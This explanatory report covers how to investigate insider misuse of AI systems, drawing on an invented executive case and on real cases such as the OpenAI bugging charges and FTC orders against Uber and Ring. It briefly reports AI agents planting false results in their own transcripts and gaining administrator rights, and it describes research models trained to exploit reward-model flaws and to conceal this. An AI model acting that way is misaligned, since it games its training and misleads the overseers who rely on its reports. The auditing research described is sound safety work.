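| Tuesday, 21:04 | Account exec-07 sends its first prompt | The company |
| Tuesday, 21:04 to 21:15 | The restricted model's servers are busy | The cloud supplier |
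| Tuesday, 21:10 | Someone searches the customer database for the journalist's email address | The company |
| Tuesday, 21:40 | The executive's phone sends twelve names to a project manager | The company and the project manager |
| Wednesday, 08:30 | The engineer sees the list | The engineer, from memory |

Clocks often disagree. If the landlord's door system runs four minutes fast, it will record the executive's 20:52 arrival as 20:56. The investigator can measure the error by opening the door at a known time, though the clock may have drifted since that Tuesday. The error makes no difference here, but it would if the system recorded her leaving at 21:06, because she would actually have left at 21:02, two minutes before the first prompt.

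Gaps in the timeline are also useful evidence. A real safety test would normally have a plan written beforehand and results recorded afterwards, and the research team has neither.

### From the account to the person

The entry for exec-07 shows that somebody used the executive's security key, a small device that staff plug in when they log in. Her assistant might know where she keeps it. Her badge opened the door twelve minutes before the session, but somebody could have borrowed that too. The message at 21:40 is better evidence, because it contains the same twelve names in the same order as the model's output. An impostor would have needed her key, her badge, her phone and a reason to send the results to one of her colleagues.

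Sometimes an investigator has to trace a piece of text back to the account that produced it. Suppose the journalist had obtained a page of the file, but nobody knew which of the 40 people with access to the model had made it. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) describes a warrant that asked OpenAI for whichever ChatGPT account had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific responses. A request that specific was very unlikely to identify the wrong account. A request for every account that had mentioned the journalist's name would also include press officers preparing for his interview.

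### Testing the other explanations

The timeline shows no unfamiliar computer, no unusual location and no sign that the executive was elsewhere. The investigator would expect at least one of these if a thief had used her login.

An AI agent acting alone is a more serious possibility than it was a few years ago. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over a company system, and some planted false results in their own transcripts. The executive may well have an AI assistant that can log in on her behalf. The investigator should check whether the prompts came from her keyboard or from another program. If the assistant sent them, its records should contain the task she gave it. She would be much less to blame if she had asked for "background on Thursday's interview" than if she had asked who was leaking.

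Planted evidence is hardest to rule out when the suspect's enemies run the systems. A forger would have had to create the session before midnight and also fake matching activity in the cloud supplier's records and the landlord's door system. The investigator can list the few people who had administrator rights that evening and examine what they did. An investigator who relied on the company's log alone could not rebut a claim that the evidence was planted.

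A simple calculation shows how much the outside records add. Bayes' rule says that

$$\frac{P(\text{she did it} \mid E)}{P(\text{someone else did} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{she did it})}{P(\text{someone else did})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{she did it})}{P(E \mid \text{someone else did})}$$

where $E$ is the new evidence. Suppose that after reading the log the investigator thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that the executive ran the session. The door record and the message from her phone would be there 90% of the time if she did it, and perhaps 3% of the time if someone else did. That multiplies the odds by 30, to 270 to 1, or more than 99%.

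Multiplying by 30 again for camera footage from the security team would be a mistake, because the same team keeps the session log, and anyone there who forged one could probably have forged the other.

### The finding in the invented case

Before reaching a finding, the investigator shows the executive the evidence and asks for her explanation. She says it was an informal test that she never got round to writing up. The investigator might then reach these conclusions, with invented figures for confidence:

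| Conclusion | Confidence | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The session took place as logged | 99% | Somebody changed details before midnight |
| The executive ran it | 99%, if it took place | Someone close to her had her key, badge and phone |
| It was not a real safety test | 95%, if she ran it | She was testing the model and told nobody |
| The head of security knew that | About 60% | They signed the form without thinking |
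| The chief executive wanted it done | No finding | The only evidence is a remark that it would be nice to know who was talking |

The case against the executive depends on the first three conclusions all being true, which has a probability of about 93%. That is enough for most employers to act, though a criminal court might require more. The evidence gets weaker further up the organisation because people rarely put hints in writing.

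### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 American prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at OpenAI, with secretly recording conversations there. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence, some of which comes from his alleged use of AI systems.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The room had no camera at the time. But an Associated Press story carried by KSAT reports that cameras elsewhere had filmed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, though he was not authorised to use it. That is weak evidence by itself,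 since people walk past rooms they aren't allowed to enter.

CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* describes evidence from two AI tools. The complaint alleges that Alfozan used a "productivity tool" to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. Between 24 and 30 September, someone also used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask about building, hiding and remotely accessing an audio recorder. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) quotes a prompt about how to "encrypt the SD card", and the recorder's contents were encrypted. This match connects the account to the device, but prosecutors still have to show that he, rather than his wife, typed the prompts.

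OpenAI then put a camera in the room. On 5 October the camera filmed Alfozan entering and looking behind the television. The same day, he left a bag unattended in another room, and security staff found his identity card, his wallet and a similar recorder inside. The recorder in the bag is stronger evidence than the footage, because if staff had heard about the discovery, other people might also have looked behind the television out of curiosity.

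After his arrest, prosecutors obtained audio files from his personal laptop. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report, puts them at more than 160 hours, including a recording of at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. These recordings may be the strongest evidence, partly because they did not come from OpenAI's systems.

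The dates are puzzling, however. Prosecutors say that he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, but OpenAI dated the recorder's installation to about 28 September, and the reported chatbot prompts began only on 24 September. The recordings may come from an earlier device, or he may have installed and removed the same one several times.

In this case the operator, OpenAI, was also the complainant. It found the device, supplied the footage, searched the bag and used its own models to identify a suspect before going to the FBI. It was right to involve an outside body, but the defence still needs to check what the company provided. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 17 November the judge worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors oppose the defence's plan to review the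 evidence with Claude. The defence has some reason to want a model that OpenAI did not make, but the evidence may include OpenAI's confidential meetings, and Claude belongs to a rival.

The evidence about his motive is much weaker. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that prosecutors cited one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for him, his wife and their baby, and his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for an AI project. His lawyers said his wife had to leave the country under immigration rules, and that electronic devices in his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box. They have described him as an over-curious tinkerer.

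In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. But The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that on 24 November a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on the engineer's computer. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered the engineer's release that day on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

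### The CIA and the Senate's computers

In the OpenAI case, the operator's control of its systems helped the investigation. An operator can also use that control against investigators, as the US Senate's intelligence committee found when it examined the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. Starting in 2009, committee staff read millions of pages on a computer network that the CIA had set up, which included a shared drive reserved for their work.

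Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, told the Senate in March 2014 that about 920 documents or pages had disappeared from the staff's system in 2010. She said the CIA first denied removing them, then blamed contractors, and finally said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied.

In January 2014 the CIA suspected that the staff had obtained an internal review it had not meant to give them, and CIA employees searched the staff's side of the network. Feinstein learned of the search from the CIA's director, John Brennan. The committee had no log of its own that would have revealed the search, while the CIA could see much of what the committee was doing. The agency's acting chief lawyer also asked the Justice Department to consider a criminal investigation of the staff. The department declined to pursue either side.

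The CIA's inspector general reported in July 2014 that five employees, two lawyers and three computer specialists, had improperly accessed the committee's drive or caused others to do so. He also found that the complaint to the Justice Department was based on inaccurate information, and that the three specialists had not been candid with his investigators. Brennan, who had publicly dismissed Feinstein's accusation, apologised to her.

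Brennan then appointed an accountability board of three CIA officers and two outsiders, led by the former senator Evan Bayh. In January 2015 the board recommended no discipline. It reasoned that the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed who could look at what, and that the employees had acted reasonably in response to a possible security breach.

The two inquiries mostly agreed that the search had happened but disagreed about whether it broke a rule. On the second question, an unclear agreement helped the CIA, which had done the search. Brennan had also chosen the people who judged his staff. The board may have been right that the rules were unclear, but the CIA was partly responsible for that.

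An investigator at an AI company should work on machines that the company does not run, or at least have someone outside the company log who opens the investigator's files. METR's six employees at Anthropic use company laptops, so the company could in principle see what they read. That is tolerable for safety research, but much less so if they start investigating an executive.

### Spyware records in Italy

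Italian prosecutors have had to compare an intelligence agency's own records with evidence from its targets' phones. The Israeli company Paragon sells governments Graphite, a program that gets into phones and can read private messages. In early 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, warned a number of users that their phones might have been infected. They included Francesco Cancellato, who edits the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia of Mediterranea, a charity that rescues migrants at sea.

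A parliamentary committee reported in June 2025 that AISI, Italy's domestic intelligence agency, had used Graphite against Casarini and Caccia with legal authorisation. The report left open who had attacked Cancellato.

Prosecutors in Rome and Naples asked police specialists and university professors to examine the phones of seven people who had complained. *Caso Paragon, depositata ai pm la consulenza* (2026), published by the Italian journalists' union FNSI, quotes the prosecutors' account of the results. The experts found traces of malware on only three phones, belonging to Casarini, Caccia and Cancellato. All three phones were probably infected in the early hours of 14 December 2024, and the experts thought the infections might be part of a single campaign.

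The prosecutors then inspected AISI's Graphite server through a legal procedure for obtaining material from intelligence agencies. They found that night's operations against Casarini and Caccia but no trace of one against Cancellato. In March 2026 they concluded that nothing so far linked AISI to the attack on him. Sky TG24's *Caso Paragon, pm* (2026) reports that they had also questioned the heads of AISI and of AISE, the foreign intelligence agency, as witnesses. The investigation continued against unknown persons, and no court seems to have ruled on who attacked Cancellato.

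Another Graphite customer, perhaps AISE or a foreign government, may have attacked Cancellato on the same night, though that would be quite a coincidence. Somebody could also have removed the operation from AISI's server, or run it in a way the server did not record. The server's records matched the phones of Casarini and Caccia, but AISI had already acknowledged those operations, so the match is weak evidence that the records were complete. Comparing them with a copy held outside AISI would be a much better test. Paragon said in 2025 that it had offered Italy a way to check whether anyone had used its system on Cancellato, and that the authorities had declined. Italian officials disputed this account.

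The forensic evidence is not conclusive either, because a lack of traces on a phone does not prove that nobody attacked it. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in June 2025 that Graphite had infected the iPhone of Ciro Pellegrino, one of Cancellato's colleagues. The prosecutors' experts also examined his phone and found no traces of infection. Their examination came later and may have had less to find, because phones overwrite some of their logs. One of the teams may also be wrong.

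### Investigating a loyalty trained into a model

An investigator may also suspect that somebody trained a model to serve one person in secret. The session logs might show no wrongdoing, because it happened months earlier, during training.

The training records are the best place to start. They should include the data, the code, the settings for each run, and who started and approved it. The investigator looks for data that nobody can account for, late changes to the instructions for scoring the model's answers, and extra training runs without a clear purpose. Searching the data for the suspected beneficiary's name is worthwhile, but the search is easy to evade because the data could describe the person without naming them.

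Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the model began to favour the chief executive at one of 64 checkpoints, the investigator can find which one in six tests by testing the middle checkpoint, discarding the half that cannot contain the change, and repeating. This assumes that the behaviour persisted once it appeared and that the test can detect it. The investigator can then examine the data added just before that checkpoint and trace it to an account, and from there to a person, as in the executive's case.

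Behavioural tests can compare how a model treats different people. An investigator might send thousands of pairs of requests that differ only in whether they concern the chief executive or a rival, and count how often the model helps with each. A difference does not prove that anyone planted it, because a model might favour its maker's chief executive after being trained on many flattering articles. Sending the same requests to an earlier checkpoint or another company's model would give a useful comparison.

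The main problem is that tests can miss rare behaviour. A few thousand tests would probably reveal a loyalty that affected one conversation in 1,000, but a million tests would probably miss one that appeared only after a secret phrase.

### Anthropic's exercise on hidden objectives

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether investigators could find a goal deliberately trained into a model. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, first trained the model on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of the flaws and to avoid admitting this when asked.

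The model also exploited flaws that it had only read about. This suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models, not just specific habits.

Four teams that did not know the goal then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model requests, as a customer would, and did not find it.

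The successful teams combined conversations with the model, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret. A suspicious answer about chocolate might lead to an internal feature connected with reward models, and from there to the invented documents. In a follow-up study, the researchers found that the model could reveal its goal when they got it to write the user's side of a conversation, because they had trained only the assistant's side to keep the goal secret.

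The exercise is good evidence that access matters, but four teams are a small sample, and one comparison cannot separate the value of the weights from that of the data. The teams also had reason to expect there was something to find. The training data described the flaws in plain English, and a chief executive who planted a loyalty in a model would probably delete or disguise such documents.

Later work has used AI agents as the investigators. Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's agent the same kind of puzzle in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the results of many attempts. An investigator could run hundreds of attempts, but would still need a person to check which of the resulting theories was true.

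*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a wider test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and do not disclose it when asked. Some are secretly loyal to a particular country. An AI investigator did best with tools that sent the models many varied prompts, and tools for examining the models' internals helped less. This weakens the case for always insisting on access to the weights, at least when the investigator is an AI agent.

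Models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to expose than models that learned it from examples. The model in Anthropic's 2025 exercise was first trained on invented documents, so it was probably one of the easier kinds to expose. Detection rates stayed low in the experiments with narrow secret loyalties, which also suggests that outsiders who can only send prompts should not be confident in a clean result. If the training records are missing and the tests find nothing, the investigator should report that the question is still open.

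## Publishing the findings and acting on them

The findings in the invented case range from near certainty that the executive ran the session to no finding about the chief executive. A company statement that it had "taken appropriate action" would hide those differences, and an oral briefing like the one that reportedly ended OpenAI's review of Sam Altman would hide them too. Outsiders need a written report to judge the result.

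### What the report should contain

| Part | What it might contain in the executive's case |
|---|---|
| Terms of reference | The directors' full instructions: establish who ran the session, why, and who knew. Any later change, with its date |
| Evidence seen | The session log and its outside fingerprints, the cloud supplier's records, the landlord's door records, 14 interviews |
| Evidence refused or missing | Interview notes that the company withheld as privileged; messages that the executive's phone had deleted automatically |
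| Method | How the investigator chose which sessions to read, what an AI model sorted and what a person read |
| Findings | Each conclusion, with its confidence and the main remaining doubt |
| Redactions | The investigator removed the journalist's address; the company removed the unreleased model's name |

An account of the evidence the investigator did not see is the easiest part of the report to leave out. If the company withheld the chief executive's messages, for example, finding no sign of an order from above means little. The report should also distinguish between finding no evidence of something and finding that it did not happen, because many readers will treat them as the same.

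Each redaction needs a reason, and the investigator should be free to say publicly how it affects the conclusions, as Apollo Research can at OpenAI. But readers can't tell from a list of redactions whether someone left a fact out of the public version altogether, as MI5 left out the commissioner's view that it had broken its policy. A regulator or judge should therefore get the full report and check that the public version does not mislead.

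### People named and people harmed

The Inquiry Rules 2006 give British public inquiries a workable rule on fairness. An inquiry cannot publish significant criticism of a person without first sending them a warning letter and giving them a reasonable chance to reply. An executive's lawyers could use this to delay the report for months, so the investigator should set a deadline of a few weeks. Somebody who did not run the inquiry should then decide on any punishment and hear any appeal. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed say they never received a written explanation.

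The investigator also has to decide whom to name. There is a good case for naming the executive, because she is senior and the evidence against her is strong. If the investigator is 60% sure that the head of security knew the safety test was a sham, that is not enough to justify announcing it. The report can fairly state that the head of security approved a test that had no plan. It should leave out the engineer's name and any details that would identify him.

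As soon as the evidence is safe, somebody should tell the journalist what the file contained, which of his conversations the model opened, who received the results and whether any copies remain. The twelve employees on the list deserve to be told too, because a manager may already have treated them as leakers.

European data-protection law requires an organisation to tell people about a breach of their data that is likely to put them at high risk. Under the narrower rule in British surveillance law, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner has to tell a person about an official error only if the error is serious and telling them is in the public interest. None of the errors the intelligence agencies reported in 2024 triggered that duty.

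### Whether the misuse is a crime

No American, British or EU law seems to make an insider's misuse of an AI system an offence in itself, so prosecutors have to rely on laws about hacking, stalking, trade secrets or personal data. The new AI laws mostly punish developers. California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation against a large developer that breaks its transparency rules, but not against its executives.

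The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. An executive entitled to open customer records could use the same defence. The court left open whether a written policy is enough to put data off limits or the system must block access, so a company should use both measures.

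British law is stricter with employees. In 1999 the House of Lords held that an American Express employee could break the Computer Misuse Act by opening customer accounts she had no authority to view, even though she was allowed to use the system.

Both laws depend on permission, which the operator normally gives. If the chief executive had approved the search, the defence could argue that the access was authorised. A law that bans certain purposes avoids this problem. Georgia makes it a crime to use police licence-plate data for anything other than law enforcement, which helps explain the state's many arrests. A similar law for AI could ban the use of privileged access to compile files on people without a lawful reason. Legislators would need to word it carefully, because a vague ban on "improper" use could also catch safety researchers.

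### Consequences for employees, managers and leaders

An employee who acted alone should lose their access at once and, if the finding holds up, usually their job. Prosecution makes sense for stalking, theft or sabotage. An operator may prefer a quiet resignation, but that leaves the person free to do the same thing at another AI company. Several of the NSA staff on the inspector general's list resigned or retired before the agency had disciplined them.

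If managers knew about the misuse or avoided asking, dismissing only the employee teaches everyone else to avoid putting orders in writing. The managers should face discipline too, and the company should pay a civil penalty for failing to control access. In the United States, a first violation may carry no such penalty. In *Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2018), an FTC commissioner complained that the agency could not fine companies for breaking the FTC Act in their handling of data. It can fine a company up to $53,088 per violation for later breaking a settlement order, according to National Law Review's *Recent Developments Signal Shift In FTC Enforcement Strategy, Not Enforcement Priorities* (2026).

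If a company's leaders ordered the misuse, fining the company does little to punish them. The board should remove them, and regulators can sometimes pursue them personally. Mondaq's *FTC Updates (September 14–25, 2026)* (2026) describes a $100 million judgment against both the payments company FleetCor and its chief executive in a case about hidden fees.

If a state body is responsible for the misuse, it may take a judge to change its conduct. New York's police have worked since 1985 under the Handschu agreement, a court settlement on political surveillance. After reports that officers had spied on Muslims, a 2017 revision added a civilian lawyer to the committee that reviews such investigations, with the right to report violations to the judge. Court supervision had not prevented the spying, which took place under the agreement after a judge loosened it in 2003.

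### Uber's promise to watch its staff

Two FTC settlements dealt with companies whose staff could look up customers. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Uber, a news article in November 2014 reported that an Uber executive had suggested hiring researchers to investigate the personal lives of journalists who criticised the company. A day later, another article described "God View", an internal tool that tracked riders and displayed their personal information. Uber replied that it strictly prohibited staff from looking up riders without a legitimate business reason, and that specialists monitored access "on an ongoing basis".

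The FTC alleged that this was false. Uber built an automated monitoring system that December, but had not designed or staffed it to cover thousands of employees, and stopped using it around August 2015. From then until May 2016, Uber did not follow up alerts promptly. For about the first six months of that period, it monitored access only to the accounts of prominent users, such as its own executives, unless an employee reported a colleague.

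The FTC charged Uber with deceiving customers about its monitoring of staff access to personal data and about its data security. It did not charge the company with the snooping itself, so the case over staff access depended on Uber having promised to monitor it.

Uber agreed to settle with the FTC in August 2017. That November the FTC learned that hackers had stolen more data a year earlier, while the agency was investigating Uber, and that Uber had paid them $100,000 and kept the theft secret. The FTC withdrew the settlement, strengthened it and approved the final version in October 2018.

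A jury later convicted Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, of two crimes, including obstruction of justice, for hiding a breach from investigators, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The appeal court rejected his challenge in March 2025, and a year later he asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Hiding the breach was easier to prosecute than looking up riders would have been.

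### Ring and its customers' videos

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch any customer's videos before September 2017. In the summer of 2017, one employee spied on at least 81 women, viewing thousands of their recordings. A colleague reported him, but her supervisor told her it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor passed the report on only after noticing that the employee was watching just "pretty girls", and Ring then dismissed him.

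Staff or a whistleblower also reported the later incidents. One employee watched a colleague's recordings, and a contractor set up unauthorised access to customers' videos. A former employee had allegedly given people cameras and then watched them through the cameras. Ring had no basic monitoring of access before February 2019, so the FTC concluded that the company had no idea how often such incidents had happened.

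Uber and Ring both settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The table compares the FTC's *Decision and Order* on Uber with the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) on Ring.

| Term | Uber, 2018 | Ring, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 years | 20 years |
| Payment to the FTC | None | $5.8 million |
| Staff access | "Reasonable controls", with no particular monitoring system | Staff may view videos only for listed reasons; Ring must log every viewing |
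| Outside assessments | After 180 days, then every two years; all go to the FTC | After one year, then every two years; the later ones go to the FTC only on request |
| Assessor | Uber proposes, the FTC approves | Ring proposes, the FTC approves; findings cannot rely mainly on management's word |
| Company's own account | A sworn report after one year | A sworn report after one year, and a certificate from the chief executive every year |
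| Incident reports | When another law requires Uber to notify a government body | The same, or when a breach affects ten or more accounts |

Ring also had to delete videos from before March 2018 that staff had reviewed for research, and any models or algorithms developed from them, unless that was technically infeasible. If an AI company trained a model on conversations its staff had read improperly, a similar order might cost it far more than a fine.

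The Ring order is the better model for an AI operator because it requires a log. But its incident-reporting rule might not cover someone who spies on one person. Ring might not have had to report the employee who watched a colleague, and an AI company under the same terms might not have to report the search for the journalist.

The order did little for the women affected. Ring had to email everyone who had an account before February 2018 with the FTC's allegation that "a limited number of employees" had viewed videos without permission, although the FTC had argued in its complaint that nobody knew how many incidents there had been. The order did not require Ring to tell the 81 women that they were among those affected.

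Little is public about how well either company has complied. Slaughter explained that the FTC monitors compliance in private, often through continuing contact with the company. Uber should have sent four assessments by now, and the public can request copies with the secrets removed. Ring's second assessment covered the two years to June 2026, and the FTC may not have asked for it. The agency sent Ring's customers more than $5.6 million in refunds in April 2024. It does not seem to have publicly accused either company of breaking its order, but outsiders would not hear about a breach that the two sides resolved privately.

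### Assessors whom the company chooses and pays

Under both orders the company finds and hires its own assessor, who therefore has a reason to please it. Facebook's assessor under an earlier FTC order, the accounting firm PwC, reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. But the period it assessed included December 2015, when Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data through an app. PwC may have been wrong because it was too trusting, because Facebook told it too little, or because the order required it to assess the wrong thing.

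Two privacy groups criticised the Uber order in 2018. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, wanted audits against fixed criteria, because a company can largely set its own standard in an assessment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wanted the FTC to require an automated system for reporting improper access by staff. Both groups wanted the FTC to publish the results. The FTC (2018) replied that the assessor had to certify that Uber's controls were effective, and that Uber could face large penalties if its safeguards were unreasonable. It declined to require the reporting system because the case concerned false statements. Slaughter would have preferred to publish Uber's assessments, but warned that they would not give a complete picture of Uber's compliance.

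The Ring order adopted part of this advice. Assessors must identify the evidence behind their findings and state how many hours each team member worked. They cannot use trade secrecy or legal privilege to withhold their documents from the FTC. But Ring can still withhold privileged material from the assessors.

How to pay assessors without encouraging leniency remains unsolved. A regulator could choose the assessor, pay them from a fund the company contributes to, and replace them every few years. This would cost the company about the same and remove most of the incentive to be lenient. Giving the assessor a narrower task would also help. Amway's proposed FTC settlement of September 2026 requires an independent auditor to check the company's sales records regularly, which leaves less room for leniency than judging whether controls are "reasonable". An AI company's auditor could count the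 restricted-model sessions that had no matching project.

The orders may also become shorter. *US FTC chairman may revamp 20-year antitrust, consumer protection orders* (Swift and Vasant, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson has told his staff to review the 20-year term, which he considers out of step with other federal agencies. Lawyers who represent companies argue that technology changes too quickly for such long orders. This is a reasonable argument for AI, since a company may replace its models and its access system several times in two years. For the same reason, a shorter order with a check every six months would probably protect people better than a long one with a check every two years.

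### A year later

The directors should set the date of the follow-up when they appoint the investigator, so that nobody can quietly cancel it. The investigator, or another outsider with the same access, should carry out the follow-up after a year and publish the result. For a state body, an inspectorate or a parliamentary committee could do this. The company's own sworn report is a useful starting point, because lying in it is a crime, but Uber's false assurances in 2014 show why somebody else should check the records.

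The number of cases found is a poor measure of progress, since better monitoring finds more of them. Suppose reviewers found 8 abusive sessions in the year before the reforms and 12 in the year after. If staged tests showed that they caught 40% of abuse in the first year and 80% in the second, the real totals were probably about 20 and 15, so misuse seems to have fallen even though reviewers found more cases.

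Even that evidence is weak. If the true rate had stayed at 20 a year, reviewers catching 80% of the cases would still find 12 or fewer in about one year in five by chance. The test results are uncertain too. An operator with few cases would need several years of data before it could confidently claim that misuse had become rarer.

Other changes show up sooner. Reviewers should catch misuse after a few sessions rather than hundreds, and their own checks should uncover more of it than victims or colleagues do. At Ring, staff or a whistleblower reported every known incident, so finding a case through the log would have been progress. A larger share of sensitive sessions should have a genuine project behind them, and emergency access should become less common.

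Insiders might also respond to better monitoring by moving to machines without logging. If logged misuse falls but the cloud supplier's bills show more unexplained computing, the operator has no grounds to claim an improvement.
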